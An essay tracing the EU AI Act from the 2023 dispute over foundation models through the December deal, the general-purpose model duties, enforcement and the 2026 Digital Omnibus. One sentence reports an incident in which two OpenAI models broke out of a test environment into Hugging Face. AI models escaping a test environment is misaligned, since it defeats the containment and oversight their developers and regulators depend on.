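One argument for the three governments' position was that it was consistent with the rest of the Act, which regulated uses of AI such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A language model has no such use until someone deploys it. Legislators in 2023 also knew little about how to test these models, and a code is much easier to rewrite than a regulation. Finally, strict rules might have protected the American companies they were supposed to restrain, because the cost of a documentation team is a far greater burden for a company with a few dozen employees than for Microsoft.

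Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to codes alone. They argued that some faults can be fixed only where they arise. If a model's training data are biased, every company building on it would have to discover the problem separately, and none could retrain the model. Associations of small businesses made the same argument, because their members were more likely to buy models than to build them. Regulating only uses also misses harms from uses that no customer declares. Someone who gets a chatbot to help write malware is not putting a high-risk product on the market, and only the model's developer can prevent that misuse.

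Parliament had the better argument on this point. The governments' concern about cost was a reason to keep the duties light and limit the expensive ones to a few companies, which the October compromise already did. Their concern about consistency was harder to answer, and the final Act avoids it by giving general-purpose models their own rules.

The sovereignty argument weakened somewhat in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Several members of Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had ended up helping a large American company. However, the investment was small, and it doesn't affect whether the risks lie in models or in their uses.

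### Two levels of duties

Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed a compromise in a note to the other governments on 28 November. The note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), kept binding duties in the law and let companies use codes of practice to show that they met them. The three governments thus got the codes they wanted, but as a way to show compliance with obligations they had opposed. Negotiators based the final rules on this structure in the talks of 6 to 8 December.

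The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and sets these duties:

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
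| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption covers only developers who publish the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its architecture and use. Their licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. They must still meet the two copyright-related duties, and they lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk.

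The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, would have needed more than 230 trillion tokens to reach it, far more than anyone was using. That weakens the claim that the October compromise threatened Mistral in 2023, though the company was planning to grow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, used about twice the threshold.

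Spain's note had put the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Outside estimates place GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, so GPT-4, then the most capable model on sale, would have fallen below it. But the note also covered any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which would probably have included GPT-4. In the final Act, having that many business users is only one of the factors the Commission weighs when it decides whether to add a model to the list.

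Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can check it without first agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities. A provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add models trained with less compute to the category, or move the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, so a category that initially covered one or two companies had become fairly crowded.

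### The rules in practice

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the law's requirements and show how they do so.

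For the first year the Commission had no power to punish anyone. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July 2026, just before the year ended, OpenAI confirmed a serious incident in which two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and urged the Commission's AI Office to use its coming powers more actively.

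Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Euronews (2026) said in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

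On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. As Mätzler reports, the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or carried systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, so the start-up with the exam software can now complain if its supplier withholds information it needs.

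## The December 2023 deal and the law's effect beyond Europe

Ryan-Mosley's last newsletter on the negotiations, "Why the EU AI Act was so hard to agree on", went out on Friday 8 December 2023, before the deal. Williams recommended it the following Monday but referred readers to The Algorithm, the magazine's AI newsletter, for the outcome.

Heikkilä's article, as AIPressRoom reposted it, listed takeaways from the finished deal, starting with binding rules on transparency and ethics for an industry she called "a Wild West". Ryan-Mosley's December piece covered the dispute, so it cannot be the source for claims about what negotiators finally agreed.

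### Three days of talks

The institutions had planned to finish on Wednesday 6 December. Williams described them as missing a deadline, though no rule required a deal that day. The European election of June 2024 was the more serious deadline. IAPP (2023) described growing pressure to pass the law before voters chose a new Parliament and a new Commission took office, since different negotiators might have reopened everything.

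Talks began on Wednesday afternoon and ran for 22 hours. Negotiators took general-purpose AI first, and Fortune (2023) reported that officials were increasingly confident of a deal early on Thursday, but the session ended without one. Negotiators did agree in principle on foundation models, the subject on which France, Germany and Italy had revolted in November. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reports that they were still divided over which police practices to ban, and put off those bans and the national security exemption until Friday.

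On Friday the two sides examined proposals in separate rooms between technical meetings. Agence Europe had counted more than 32 hours of discussion when it went to press, and the safeguards for police use of remote biometric identification were still unresolved. Parliament gave up its full ban, and the deal came around midnight. Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, reported it at 7.05 pm on Friday, New York time, when it was already Saturday in Brussels, which is why some accounts date the agreement to 8 December and others to 9 December.

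In a January 2024 newsletter, syndicated by Government Technology as *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI*, Ryan-Mosley wrote that the "last-hour discussions" had been "hung up on a fight over foundation models". This fairly describes the last month of talks, but negotiators spent the last hours on policing. Ryan-Mosley's June 2023 forecast of a "major legislative battle" over biometrics was closer to what happened on the final day.

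### An agreement without a text

Parliament and the Council usually end a trilogue with agreed wording. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains that this time they settled the last open topics only "at a principles level" and left the drafting to officials. After three days of bargaining, they had run out of time to write the legal text. Negotiators can agree overnight on a principle such as "police may search for trafficking victims if a judge agrees", but a legal text also needs definitions, time limits and consistent references in other articles.

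Officials held the first of 11 scheduled drafting meetings on 12 December. IAPP listed biometric surveillance by governments and the regulation of foundation models, the two hardest subjects of the previous week, among the issues still to be settled. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who had followed the talks closely, said on a Tech Policy Press podcast that the public had no new draft to review and called the deal "still a moving target". He thought France and Germany might speak out against it but doubted they would vote against the law.

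He was right about the vote. Ambassadors from all 27 member states approved the finished text in February 2024. The European Parliament endorsed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval in May. The law's final wording did not yet exist when Heikkilä and others wrote about the deal in December.

### Forecasts and actual dates

Ryan-Mosley's June estimate of "around two years" was a single figure for a law that takes effect in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original text allowed six months before the bans applied, a year for general-purpose models, two years for most other rules and three for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the high-risk duties in the last two groups.

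| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now | Time since the June 2023 newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 1 year 7 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 2 years 1 month |
| Most other rules, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 3 years 1 month |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 4 years 5 months |
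| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 5 years 1 month |

The general-purpose rules, like the bans, roughly fitted the estimate. But enforcement was due to start later than these early dates suggest. The chapter on penalties did not apply until six months after the bans, and Xinhua reported that, according to the Commission, enforcement of the bans would begin in August 2026.

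On 5 January 2024, Ryan-Mosley, Heikkilä and their colleague Zeyi Yang published a second set of forecasts in an outlook for the year, which was reposted as Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024). They correctly expected formal approval in the first half of 2024. In their most optimistic scenario, the bans would apply by the end of that year, but they began to apply about a month later. The forecasts also gave the right transition periods for foundation models (one year) and most other companies (two years), but left out the third year for regulated products.

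Their least accurate prediction was about the AI Liability Directive. They wrote that it "will ensure" compensation for people harmed by AI and expected negotiations to pick up in 2024, but the Commission later abandoned the directive.

It is harder to tell which of these forecasts were Ryan-Mosley's. The Europe section reuses Heikkilä's phrase "a free pass", so Heikkilä may have drafted it. In her own January newsletter, Ryan-Mosley gave no dates for the EU. She predicted that putting the Act into practice "certainly won't be seamless", which was vague but has held up well.

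### The Digital Omnibus

Much of the trouble came from missing technical standards. The Act requires the maker of exam-marking software, for example, to use "sufficiently representative" data, but does not say how many pupils from which schools are enough. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows an officially published standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

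The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a set of competing drafts. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended August deadline, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have started the high-risk duties once standards and other guidance were available, by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred to fix those two dates, which gave companies certainty but means the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

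The amendment nearly came too late. Talks broke down in April 2026 even though both sides had already agreed on the new dates. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* warned that companies might have to meet the old 2 August deadline. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said European companies that had done their homework "now face regulatory chaos".

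The two sides then reached a deal, which the European Parliament approved in June by 423 votes to 57. There were 174 abstentions, more than three times as many as in the vote on the original Act. The amending regulation is dated 8 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the deadline it postponed.

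Besides changing dates, the Omnibus bans AI tools that undress people in pictures and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. It also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements, because machinery already has its own safety law. Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had asked for this change, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

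Critics object to the Omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the EU only delayed the requirements. That is largely true for the exam software, whose maker must eventually do nearly the same work, but less true for a manufacturer of industrial robots, which is now regulated mainly by a different law.

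Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of Parliament, worried instead that the delay would encourage companies to put their riskiest products on the market early. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, made the same point to Tech Policy Press. Companies have this incentive because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that sells exam software to private schools in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches a month later would need one. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The original Act had the same exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it.

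### How the Act binds foreign companies

In June 2023 Ryan-Mosley quoted Metsola's claim that the EU was "setting the global standard" but did not explain how a European law could do that. The January outlook explained that an EU law can have effects abroad because it binds foreign companies that want European customers, and because other governments may copy it.

The first route is the Act's legal scope, which covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market (Cooley, 2026). An American company that sells exam-marking software to a school in Lyon has the same duties as a French one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its documents available to the authorities.

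The outlook said more simply that a company outside the EU must comply "if it wants to do business in the trading bloc". This is slightly too broad, since a foreign bakery chain with a spam filter has almost nothing to comply with. The Act can also apply when only a system's output enters the EU, which makes the outlook's wording too narrow as well. If an employer in Lisbon pays a Boston firm to rank job applicants, the Boston firm may have to meet the high-risk duties even if its software stays in Massachusetts.

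These rules do not require the American company to treat American customers any differently. To explain how the law could still affect them, the outlook cited the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, which it described as the EU setting a global standard "by being the first to regulate". Bradford's theory depends more on the size of the European market and the cost of making separate versions than on being first. If one product for everyone is cheaper than two, a company will often build the one that satisfies the strictest large market.

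By that test, the Act's influence should vary widely from rule to rule. If a model developer publishes a summary of its training data for Europeans, everyone else can read it too. Better training data for the exam software would also benefit pupils in Ohio, because the maker is unlikely to train a worse version for them. But a vendor of emotion recognition can switch the feature off for offices in Berlin and leave it on in Dallas. Companies can also withhold products from Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license its image-reading Llama 3.2 models to companies based in the EU, although its complaint at the time was mainly about data protection law.

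### Which countries have copied it

The outlook cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a precedent for imitation and described it as "copied everywhere from California to India". The GDPR clearly shaped the laws in both places, but "copied" overstates the similarity, because California mostly lets people opt out of the sale of their data and India gives its government broad exemptions. Parliament's co-rapporteur Tudorache had similar hopes for the AI Act in June 2023, when he spoke of the Brussels effect and of global convergence. The EU was also borrowing from others. Tudorache told IAPP that Parliament's definition of AI matched the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

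South Korea has come closest to following the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, mandates labels on generated content and requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But it has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is about $20,000, compared with €35 million or more in the EU. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

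Other governments took different approaches. According to White & Case, Britain asked its existing regulators to apply five general principles instead of passing an early AI law. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties. Canada's government proposed rules for "high-impact" systems, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. China's rules for recommendation algorithms were in force in 2022, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act, and China has continued to regulate technologies one at a time.

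The outlook's prediction for the United States can be attributed to Ryan-Mosley with more confidence, because she quoted from that section in the January newsletter with the words "as I wrote in the story". The section described an American approach that was friendly to industry and left each agency to write its own rules. It also predicted that the US would grade uses of AI by risk, in "a framework similar to the EU's AI Act", and pointed to work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The resemblance was slight, because the institute's framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

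The prediction partly came true inside the federal government. In March 2024 the White House set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those rules a year later but kept a "high-impact" category. Neither set of rules bound private companies. Colorado went further in May 2024 with a law on high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but its legislators postponed it in 2025, as the EU later did with its own high-risk rules.

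In the January newsletter, Ryan-Mosley was more sceptical than Metsola had been that other countries would copy the EU's law. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the United States wanted to lead on tech regulation and "compete with a regulation-happy Europe", and called the timing of President Biden's executive order on AI strategic because it came out just before a British AI summit and the final EU talks. Ryan-Mosley was right to expect rivalry, but the US soon stopped competing to write the better rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

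After that, much of the pressure was on the EU. Businesses told it that overlapping rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, and the Omnibus was part of the Commission's response. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a shift in the EU's language from fundamental rights to competitiveness. Gstrein and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the Act could become a global benchmark if the EU enforced it effectively. Foreign governments will have no record of how the high-risk rules are enforced until at least December 2027.
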